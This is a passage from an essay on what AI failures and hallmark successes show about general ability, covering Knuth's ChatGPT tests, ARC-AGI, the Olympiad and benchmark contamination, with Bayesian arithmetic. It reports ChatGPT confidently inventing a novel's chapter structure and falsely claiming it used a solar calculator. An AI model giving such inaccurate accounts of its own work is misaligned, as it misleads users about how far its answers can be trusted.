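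Hofstadter's complaint that a model doesn't know what it doesn't know has held up better. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) covers 33 models that take both images and text. The researchers showed each model two examples of a kind of visual question and asked what percentage of 100 new ones it would get right. The average prediction was about 84%, whether the model had answered the examples correctly or failed them every time. The researchers could tell which of two kinds of question a model found harder in only 52% to 68% of cases from its own predictions, depending on the examples, compared with 94% from the average for the other models.

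### Hofstadter's change of mind

A year after his essay, Hofstadter told a podcast interviewer that AI terrified him and that he thought about it almost every day. He expected machines to become far more intelligent than people soon, perhaps in 5 years or in 20, and thought it conceivable that they would destroy humanity. He had apparently voiced similar fears in private for years.

His evidence was a long run of surprises. He mentioned Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, followed by programs that beat the best Go players, translated well, answered difficult questions, and wrote poetry. He was struck by how much faster and more knowledgeable the new systems were than he was, and astonished that anything like deep thinking could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. He told the newspaper columnist David Brooks that ChatGPT was "jumping through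 hoops I would never have imagined it could", as quoted in Boston's *The AI Revolution*.

Hofstadter came to give the systems' mistakes less weight relative to their rate of improvement. He still thought they made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, and he did not cite success on his old nonsense questions as a reason for this change. The rate is the better guide to timing, since one model's errors in June 2022 provide almost no information about the models of 2023. There is a hint of this in the essay, where Hofstadter put machine consciousness at least decades away but asked readers not to hold him to that, because his record of predicting the future was unimpressive and the world was changing faster than he had ever expected.

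Hofstadter has not decided that language models are conscious. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Marcus reproduces a letter from Hofstadter to someone who had explored language models at length and believed that the results confirmed Hofstadter's theory of the self. Hofstadter disagreed and warned his correspondent about the Eliza effect. A person can consistently deny that a machine has a self and still fear what it will be able to do.

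### Knuth's twenty questions

Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, ran a more careful test in April 2023. He thought of twenty questions while cycling home and wrote them down before seeing any answers. A graduate student put them to ChatGPT, and Knuth (2023) published all the questions and answers with his comments. Readers can count the failures themselves, which they can't do for Hinton's jokes or Hofstadter's nonsense questions. Most of Knuth's questions tested different skills, but he made two almost identical to see whether the answers would differ, and they differed dramatically.

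Knuth found ChatGPT's answers "extremely impressive" and sometimes astonishing, and he thought the prose was better than 99% of what people write. But when he asked whether the NASDAQ would rise on Saturday, ChatGPT discussed economic indicators and never mentioned that stock markets close at weekends. It used the word "the" freely in an essay that was supposed to avoid it. It also gave a confident, detailed description of the structure of Leon Uris's novel *The Haj*, with 51 chapters in three named parts, and almost all of it was invented. Knuth remarked that anyone who didn't know the book would find the nonsense nearly impossible to doubt because the tone was so confident.

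Another pair of questions shows how much a verdict depends on what the tester is looking for. Knuth asked where in Japan the sun would be directly overhead on 4 July, and ChatGPT named Kagoshima. A correspondent later told him that this was wrong, since the sun is never overhead that far north. Knuth next asked "Why did you say that?" to test whether ChatGPT could work out what "you" and "that" referred to. It replied that it had used a solar calculator, and Knuth judged that it had passed the test very well. But ChatGPT almost certainly had no such calculator, so a tester who wanted a true account of how it reached its answer would have failed the same reply.

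Knuth sent the results to the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram and said he would continue to leave such research to others. A few weeks later, Wolfram gave GPT-4 a programming question from Knuth, who called its answer the best possible.

### An open problem and a partial solution

Knuth returned to the subject in 2026 with *Claude's Cycles*, which begins "Shock! Shock!" He reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks.

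The problem concerns a grid of *m*³ points, each with coordinates *i*, *j* and *k* that run from 0 to *m* − 1. Three arrows leave every point, and each raises a different coordinate by 1, going back to 0 after *m* − 1. The task is to divide the arrows into three sets so that each set forms a single closed loop through every point. Knuth had done this for *m* = 3. His friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every *m* from 4 to 16, but nobody had a general rule.

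Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's exact words. Claude wrote and ran a series of programs, which it recorded as numbered explorations. Simple formulas failed, and a brute-force search was too slow. At exploration 15, it sorted the points into layers by the value of *s*, the remainder when *i* + *j* + *k* is divided by *m*, so that every arrow leads from one layer to the next. Searches then found solutions for particular values of *m* but no pattern, and after exploration 25 Claude noted that it needed "pure math". At exploration 30 it went back to a solution from ten explorations earlier and noticed that the choice of arrow in each layer depended on only one coordinate. Exploration 31, about an hour after the start, turned this into a general rule. For the first loop, the rule is:

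- if *s* = 0, raise *i* when *j* = *m* − 1, and otherwise raise *k*;
- if *s* is between 0 and *m* − 1, raise *k* when *i* = *m* − 1, and otherwise raise *j*;
- if *s* = *m* − 1, raise *k* when *i* = 0, and otherwise raise *j*.

Claude checked its construction for *m* = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and Stappers checked it for every odd number up to 101. These checks made it very likely that the rule works for all odd *m*, but they didn't prove it, and Knuth supplied a proof himself. He observed that *i* changes only when *s* = 0 and *j* = *m* − 1, so the first loop visits all the points with one value of *i* before moving to the next. Among the points with *i* = 0, *k* goes up by 2 each time the loop returns to the layer *s* = 0. Because *m* is odd, steps of 2 eventually reach every value of *k*, so the loop misses none of these points. Similar arguments cover the rest. Knuth then proved that exactly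 760 constructions of this general kind work for all odd *m*, including the one Claude found.

Rosendahl (2026) left out some of these details in *From the president*, a column for users of Knuth's typesetting system TeX, writing that a language model "was able to prove a conjecture" of Knuth's. Besides posing the question, Stappers told Claude to write up its progress after every run, had to remind it repeatedly, and restarted it when it stopped on random errors.

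An open problem is a much better probe than a joke or a nonsense question. The model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found, and anyone can check the result without first agreeing on what understanding is. Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days", but he doesn't discuss in his paper what this implies about danger.

It also reports that Stappers asked Claude to continue with even values of *m*, but stopped after a while because Claude could no longer even write and run its own programs correctly. An observer on 28 February could have taken this as the limit of what language models could do with the problem. By 6 March, Ho Boon Suan in Singapore had used one OpenAI model to find a construction for even *m* of 8 or more, and a newer one, GPT-5.4 Pro, to write a 14-page proof that the construction works. He told Knuth that he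 hadn't needed to edit the proof.

### Why a capable system can fail

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. When Knuth corrected ChatGPT's account of *The Haj*, he wrote that the novel has four parts and then listed five. Readers would attribute this to a lapse in performance rather than an inability to count to five.

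Arkoudas anticipated this defence of GPT-4 and rejected it. GPT-4 solved none of his 21 problems, and he argued that its errors were unlike the performance mistakes people make when they are tired or careless, which they promptly correct. In his view, a person who kept making GPT-4's errors under repeated questioning would lack basic concepts such as logical entailment. He added that he wouldn't organise international conferences on whether such a person's reasoning threatened humanity with extinction.

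Repeated questioning is the right test, and most informal probes of failure leave it out. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports experiments that used it on people. Researchers gave them simple problems, such as where Chicago is in relation to Ali if he is facing it and then turns right, and later repeated the ones each person had got wrong. People's first and second answers were only moderately consistent, so some of their errors were noise. The remark about conferences is a weaker argument, because fears about extinction mostly concern future systems, and Arkoudas limited his own claim to GPT-4.

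A test can also require abilities other than the one it is supposed to measure. *TuringSpace* (2026) describes puzzles in which a model has to act on a three-dimensional scene shown on a screen, and some of them require it to mentally rotate, fold or cut an object. The models failed this kind of puzzle 63 times, and 35 of those failures happened because the model misread the picture, before any mental rotation began. Someone who saw only the final answers would probably have blamed the models' spatial reasoning.

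A failure is weaker evidence when wording, settings or bad luck could have caused it. Suppose a tester is 50% confident that a system has some ability. If a system with the ability would still fail the probe 40% of the time for these reasons, and a system without it would fail 95% of the time, one failure lowers her confidence to about 30%. If better elicitation reduced the 40% to 5%, the same failure would lower her confidence to about 5%. Cammarata's prompt had already shown that Hofstadter's questions were closer to the first case.

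Failure becomes strong evidence when it persists across many attempts and different systems. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, has 2,876 items, and eight models all failed 461 of them in each of three runs. A model with a 20% chance of solving an item would fail it three times in a row 51% of the time. For eight such models, the probability of all 24 attempts failing would be about 0.5% if the attempts were independent. They aren't fully independent, since models trained in similar ways may share weaknesses and a few items may have wrong answer keys. But more than half of the counting items went unsolved by all eight models, which is hard to explain by bad luck or one badly worded prompt. These figures are from before the test's maintainers added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

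Most famous failures rest on much less evidence. Business Today reports that in a 2025 CBS interview, Hinton asked GPT-4 how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. GPT-4 answered two. The right answer is one, because the brothers' two sisters are Sally and one other girl. (The article gives the right number but mistakenly explains that the one sister is "Sally herself".) Hinton said he was surprised that GPT-4 still got this wrong, and suspected that GPT-5 would get it right. After the broadcast, users reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both already available, answered correctly.

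Hinton had treated GPT-4's success with the house-painting riddle as a sign that it understood. If a success raises a tester's confidence, a failure on the same kind of question has to lower it, though not necessarily by much, especially if the tester already expected occasional mistakes. Hinton did draw a modest conclusion from the Sally riddle, saying that GPT-4 was an expert at everything, though "not a very good expert".

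### Failures as evidence of unreliability

A failure can be good evidence that a system doesn't always use an ability, even when it is poor evidence that the system lacks it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google measured how often this happens. They began with widely shared social-media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes, including on questions with false premises like Hofstadter's. They then wrote new questions that people find easy, and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also had to have what they called shock value, meaning that a failure on it would look absurd in such a capable system. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

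The finished exam has 544 questions in families of four close variants. The researchers gave it to 18 models and scored them in several ways:

| Measure | Five best models |
| --- | --- |
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Family solved at least once in four tries | 100% |
| Family solved consistently, across repeated tries and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The 100% figure is strong evidence that the best models could do every kind of task in the exam, although they didn't do it every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Some of the weaker models' occasional successes may have been lucky guesses, since the number of mugs in a picture is not hard to guess in four tries. But luck can't explain much of the result for a model that is right 97% of the time.

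These figures don't give the rate at which models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. The exam is therefore a systematic version of what Hofstadter did, with the advantage that the researchers set the questions and the scoring before most of the models answered. His probe went out of date quickly, but the weakness behind it remained. Developers can correct a model's answer to any particular question, and newer models usually get it right anyway, but people keep finding new questions that models fail.

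Small error rates matter most in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, completes four steps without a mistake about 89% of the time, but twenty steps only about 54%. It can do better if it notices and corrects its mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that more reasoning before answering helped considerably with text and symbolic problems. It helped far less with errors in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On the *TuringSpace* puzzles that let models see the results of their own actions, misreading the picture still caused 85 of 129 failures.

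## Hallmark tasks that machines passed and that were then discounted

A hallmark task is one that experts said, before any machine could do it, would show real intelligence or understanding. Explaining jokes was Hinton's private example, and researchers have named others in public since the 1950s. Machines have passed most of the famous ones, and many experts then decided that those tasks had never shown much about intelligence or understanding.

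The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck described it in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979), writing that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said that it wasn't thinking. Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, from the same year, credits a shorter version to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

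People who bring up the AI effect are usually complaining about sceptics, but sceptics can be right to discount a machine's success. The machine may have used a narrow method that is useless for anything else, or the task may have turned out not to require the ability it was supposed to test. In other cases, the sceptic may have moved the standard to save a belief that machines can't think.

The date of an objection helps to tell these cases apart. Someone who said beforehand that a machine might pass without understanding anything can't have invented the objection to explain the result away. An objection first raised after the machine passes may still be true, but it should rest on something people learned from the machine, such as how it works or what else it fails at. If it rests on something everybody already knew when experts chose the task, the standard has probably changed.

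### Chess and Go

In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess has too many sequences of moves for a machine to examine them all, so it seemed that a strong program would have to pick out the promising ones, as people do. That same year, Simon and Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

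Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that programs able to beat anyone at chess would "not be exclusively chess players". He thought they would have general intelligence and might turn down a game because they were bored and wanted to discuss poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second, partly on specialised chips, and could only play chess. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in February 1996, when Deep Blue won one game of an earlier match. "I used to think chess required thought," he told *The New York Times*. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings.

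Hofstadter discounted chess only after Deep Blue had played it at a world-class level, but he had a new reason to do so. When he linked world-class chess to general intelligence in 1979, nobody had seen a machine reach that level by searching so many positions. Deep Blue did, and its design showed that it could do nothing else, so he gave up the link.

Two months after Deep Blue's victory, George Johnson wrote in *The New York Times* that a computer's defeat of a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". The astrophysicist Piet Hut told him that this might take a hundred years or more. Less than nineteen years later, in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned from human games and from playing against itself, a more general method than Deep Blue's, but the finished program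 played only Go.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues write in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that people did not believe chess and Go were essential to building an intelligent agent, since most humans don't excel at either game and are no less intelligent for it. Newell, Shaw and Simon's paper suggests otherwise, at least for chess, and everyone knew in 1958 that most people play chess badly. The field as a whole therefore seems to have changed its standard. But accusations of moving the goalposts often compare one person's forecast with another person's discount, and a sceptic who never thought that chess showed intelligence has not changed their standard.

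### The Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he thought would be hard to pass with a trick. It uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The machine must decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase, and changing "large" to "small" reverses the answer. A rule that ignores the changed word gets one sentence of each pair wrong, so its expected score is 50%. Levesque argued that this would be a better test of understanding than Turing's.

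At a 2016 competition on the Winograd Schema Challenge, no program did much better than chance. Three years later, a system based on a large language model scored 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and within six months another reached 90.1%. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped Hector Levesque develop the challenge, had believed that solving it would lead to artificial agents capable of tasks considered unique to human intelligence. In "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", they and their co-authors concluded that solving it was weak evidence even of common sense.

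In February 2011 Hofstadter emailed Davis to predict that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding. Before the challenge was solved, Ed Hovy, a language-processing researcher, also told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably crack it with the right resources. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance. In 2013 Charles Ortiz suggested that systems should have to explain their choices, but the organisers saw no clear way to mark the explanations. Explanations of Hinton's jokes are also hard to mark.

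Hofstadter's discount is the best-documented one made before machines passed the task, and it was right about the systems of 2019. But he expected the challenge to be solved by tricks that worked on one narrow kind of sentence. Large language models solved it instead, and they turned out to be good at many other things. Kocijan and colleagues saw little evidence that such models could use common sense consistently, and they warned against reading much into ChatGPT. The best models now get nearly all of Kelly and colleagues' easy questions right on a single try. Discounting the score was correct, but anyone who also discounted the method missed the most important development in the field.

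### The Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that within about fifty years a computer would be able to imitate a person in typed conversation so well that, after five minutes, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the computer from the person. He expected that people would by then speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a version of Turing's test with 284 participants. Each questioner exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then judged which one was human. Questioners picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was prompted to act like an introverted 19-year-old who used slang, and 36% of the time without this persona. They picked the 1960s chatbot Eliza 23% of the time.

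GPT-4.5 met Turing's forecast even without the persona, since questioners correctly identified the human only 64% of the time, below his 70% threshold. They were right 77% of the time against Eliza, so a program with no claim to intelligence missed the threshold by only seven points.

Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. Doubts about the test long predate their result. Philosophers had objected since at least 1964 that human judges are fallible, and Levesque offered his schemas as a replacement partly because unintelligent chatbots had won Turing-style competitions. The study's data support the objection. Questioners made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and a witness's ignorance of something was one of the better clues that the witness was human. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without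 making it any more capable. The result is much better evidence for the narrower claim that a machine can pass as a person in a short conversation.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems over two days. In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI risk researchers who disagree about how abruptly AI will advance, estimated the probability that an AI would win gold at any of the next four contests. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his estimate as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of them.

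He also wrote that a gold medal might raise his credence in transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world on a vast scale, from 25% to 40%. An event he gave an 8% chance would thus only double his odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. He added that the update would be smaller if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems.

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model achieved a gold-medal score on the International Math Olympiad, solving five of the six problems but not the hardest. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that the model worked under the same rules as the contestants, without tools or internet access, and that the company had not used a narrow, task-specific method. Christiano confirmed the gold result when a prediction market on the question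 closed. In July 2026, AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had achieved perfect scores, a year too late to count against Christiano's 4% forecast.

Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written shortly before the 2025 contest, pointed out that Google's specialised system AlphaProof had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. Anyone who had updated on that result had less to learn from the 2025 gold, though it was new for a general language model to do this well.

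Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, then discounted the result. In remarks that Willison (2025) reproduces, he called the gold immensely impressive, but asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not." He explained that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years and requires long-term planning and consistency. He allowed that some of these obstacles might soon disappear. Although Litt discounted the result after the fact, he named the abilities he thought were missing and a task that would require them, which AI completed sixteen months later.

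### The ARC-AGI series

The researcher François Chollet devised ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge and that are meant to be unfamiliar to any machine. His organisation would count a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it could learn everything people can, at least as efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, with new versions as AI advances, so the standard changes according to a published plan.

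Scores on the first version of ARC-AGI took four years to rise from 0% to 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," Chollet wrote (quoted in Willison, 2024). The third version, launched in March 2026, puts the model into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the organisation released on 4 December, and *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (Pixel Magazine, 2026) gives some earlier ones.

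| Version | Earlier score | Later score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 91.25% (best competition entry, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's setup | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026) |

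Lukas Donkers, one of the third version's developers, discounted success on it in advance. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, he says a top score wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, but as long as the games remained unsolved, one could be very confident it hadn't. This position is coherent because a failure can be stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose a system with general ability would pass 95% of the time and one without it 40% of the time. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4 in favour of general ability, while a failure would have a ratio of 12 against it.

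When GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September, the first objection concerned its harness, the software around the model. The same model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, and *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the software with the higher score. This gap isn't evidence of a narrow method. According to ARC Prize, the provider's setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, and human players also remember their earlier reasoning. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that similar changes helped GPT-5.6 Sol, so this dispute was mostly about elicitation.

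Two well-informed people then drew different conclusions. Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected, and moved his forecast for AGI earlier. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model a genuine advance but not proof of AGI, because nobody knew how robust its new ability was. He expected it to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world.

A few days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and Marcus objected that Huang had offered no evidence or definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped write one definition of AGI and now relied on ten requirements from a bet. If these are the ten tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, Marcus stated them well before Astra existed, and the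 dates contradict the accusation. However, he could still have chosen the harder of his two published standards after seeing the result.

### Open problems in 2026

Knuth's problem about loops of arrows was obscure, but within months AI had solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics. Williams (2026) recounts the sequence in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In May, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how irregularly the prime numbers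 can be spread out.

The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In March he had explained that mathematicians prize such problems because they are "pretty sure" a solution would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Like the 1958 claim about chess, this was a claim about the abilities a solver would need.

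Nobody yet knows whether Tao was right about that. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, and independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers the next day. But it has no readable version. Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). If mathematicians find new ideas in the code, the proof will show the kind of ability that Tao had in mind. If they find an enormous assembly of known techniques, they can fairly say that the problem required less originality than they thought. They won't be moving the standard, because Tao stated the expectation beforehand.

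It's also unclear how much credit the machine deserves. Alpöge describes guiding the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Hours after his announcement, another mathematician released a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking that draft. If it is correct, humans could solve the problem without AI in 2026, and the AI-assisted proof is weaker evidence of superhuman ability.

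Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams connects this reputation to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an imaginary AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the hypothesis. Bostrom's story warns that a harmless goal can have terrible side effects, but it doesn't predict that any machine able to find the proof would be dangerous. The real proof also needed far less hardware than the one in the story.

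Williams also considers the opposite possibility, that the intelligence needed for the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding. Marcus made a similar point in September, before the proof, suspecting that Astra would do best where answers can be verified. Tests on other kinds of task can show whether this reason for discounting the proof is right.

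### What earlier hallmarks do to the next one

An expert who names a hallmark task is estimating that a system without general ability would very rarely pass it. For chess, Go and the Winograd schemas, experts underestimated how often such a system would pass.

Suppose an expert thinks that a system with general ability would pass a typical hallmark 90% of the time and a system without it 10% of the time. She holds the 10% about as firmly as if she had seen one such success in ten earlier cases. Every time a system without general ability passes a hallmark, she adds one success and one case to her record:

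| Hallmarks passed without general ability | Estimated chance for the next | Likelihood ratio of the next success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/10, or 10% | 9.0 |
| 1 | 2/11, or 18% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3/12, or 25% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 4/13, or 31% | 2.9 |

If no machine had yet passed a hallmark task without general ability, a success would raise a 20% credence in general ability to 69%. After machines have passed three hallmarks without it, the same success raises that credence to only 42%. An expert who gives the later success less weight is correcting an error about how easily a machine can pass without the ability she cares about, so she isn't moving the standard.

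Histories of the AI effect overstate the correction because they list only tasks that machines eventually passed. Systems without general ability also failed the Winograd schemas for years and Turing's test for decades. If the expert adds three such failures to her record, her estimate falls back to 4/16, or 25%, and the ratio rises to 3.6.

### One system that passes many

Deep Blue couldn't play Go, and AlphaGo couldn't work out what "it" referred to in a sentence about a suitcase. A current language model can do some of everything. On this argument, a list of specialised machines is weak evidence about a system that passes one hallmark after another without anyone rebuilding it. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* went further, suggesting that once AI could beat humans at mathematics, little else fundamental would remain.

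The arithmetic initially supports this argument. Suppose a system without general ability has a 30% chance of passing any given hallmark task, and a system with general ability has a 90% chance. If successes were independent, the first system would pass five in a row about 0.24% of the time and the second about 59% of the time. The likelihood ratio would be about 243, compared with 3 for a single success.

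But the successes are not independent if one limited skill explains several of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system without general ability would still pass 90% of problems whose answers a computer can check. Its probability of passing five such hallmarks is then 0.2 × 0.59 + 0.8 × 0.0024, or about 12%, and the ratio drops from 243 to about 4.9. Five more successes of the same kind would raise it only to 5.0. On these figures, OpenAI's 706 results in October provided hardly more evidence of general ability than the first few did.

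The evidence is mixed. Several different models passed the hallmark tasks of 2025 and 2026, but all were large language models, and individual models can do a wide range of tasks. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, and also finished a Pokémon game. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team attributes both the famous proofs and the ARC-AGI-3 scores to the same abilities, namely setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

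Yet Sol scored 7.8% with the standard setup on games that people can solve, so its success in mathematics was a poor guide to its performance on them. Some ARC-AGI scores also owe much to task-specific work. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 87.22% on the second version's public leaderboard, and attributes such results to many complementary design and training choices. A model trained from scratch with only 76 million connections, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the same leaderboard, so a system with no general ability could achieve part of that hallmark.

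The history of chess and Go is a poor guide to language models, as the argument from generality holds, because Deep Blue could only play chess. The argument's mistake is counting each success as a separate piece of evidence. If a model proved another theorem, that would now add very little evidence about its general ability. Reliable success at a long, open-ended task that is difficult to score, such as running a business for a year, would add much more.

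## Answers already in the training data

A language model can pass a test without working anything out if its training data contained the answer. Deep Blue, by contrast, had to work out its moves against Kasparov, even though its method was narrow. Contamination is the presence of a test's questions, answers or close variants in the training data. It matters a great deal for informal probes because the puzzles experts think of are often ones that thousands of people have already discussed online.

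### From exact copies to famous tests

In the simplest case, the training data contains an exact copy of the answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a set of 500 real programming tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the programmer's original fix from a fragment of one task's description, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. In another task, programming skill alone would hardly have been enough, because the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description never mentioned. GPT-5.2 passed, and its written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes.

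Reworded copies of test questions are harder to find than exact ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish it. They found reworded equivalents of every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and of 76% of the problems in a competition set. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these copies. The researchers then trained models on reworded copies of half the items in a reasoning test, at about their natural rate of 4 in 10,000. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points.

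That last result is a problem for anyone who makes up questions, because the models improved on items they had never seen copies of. A new question can still follow an old template. For example, if a tester rewrites the puzzle about ferrying a fox, a goose and a bag of grain across a river to use three cousins, one of whom quarrels with both of the others, the stock solution still works.

Developers can also train a model for a test once it becomes famous. The software developer Simon Willison has long asked each major new model to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" (SVG is a format that describes pictures in code). The prompt began as a joke and became one of the best-known informal tests in AI. After a Google keynote briefly showed a pelican on a bicycle, Willison joked that the company had found out about his test.

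Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that a company that trained for this drawing would get caught, because he would ask for other animals on other vehicles. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran that check by asking seven models to draw every combination of eight animals and six vehicles, three times each. Another model scored the 1,008 drawings from 1 to 5. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, and the pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. After he adjusted for difficulty, no model was significantly better at drawing a pelican on a bicycle than expected from its other drawings.

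The check could have missed a boost smaller than about 0.6 points. It also can't detect whether a company trains its models on SVG drawing in general, which Castillo says Google does openly. Such training would make a model better at drawing pelicans, but people could no longer infer much about its other abilities from the drawing.

A probe is therefore least likely to be contaminated by training data the first time someone uses it. Hinton's "oxy moron" joke was new when he typed it into ChatGPT, but a magazine has since published the explanation, and later models may have trained on it. This is a problem for experts who judge the speed of progress by asking each new model the same question. OpenAI reports that leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, the test it recommended as a replacement, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much of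 that rise comes from greater skill.

### What memory does to the likelihood ratio

Let *c* be the probability that a model could give the right answer from memory, whether or not it understands. If memory doesn't help, a model with understanding passes with probability *s*, and one without it passes with probability *g*, by luck or by some shortcut. The probability of a pass is then:

- with understanding, *c* + (1 − *c*)*s*;
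- without understanding, *c* + (1 − *c*)*g*.

Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio. With *s* = 0.9 and *g* = 0.1, it falls quickly as *c* rises:

| Chance that memory supplies the answer (*c*) | Pass with understanding | Pass without | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 4.8 |
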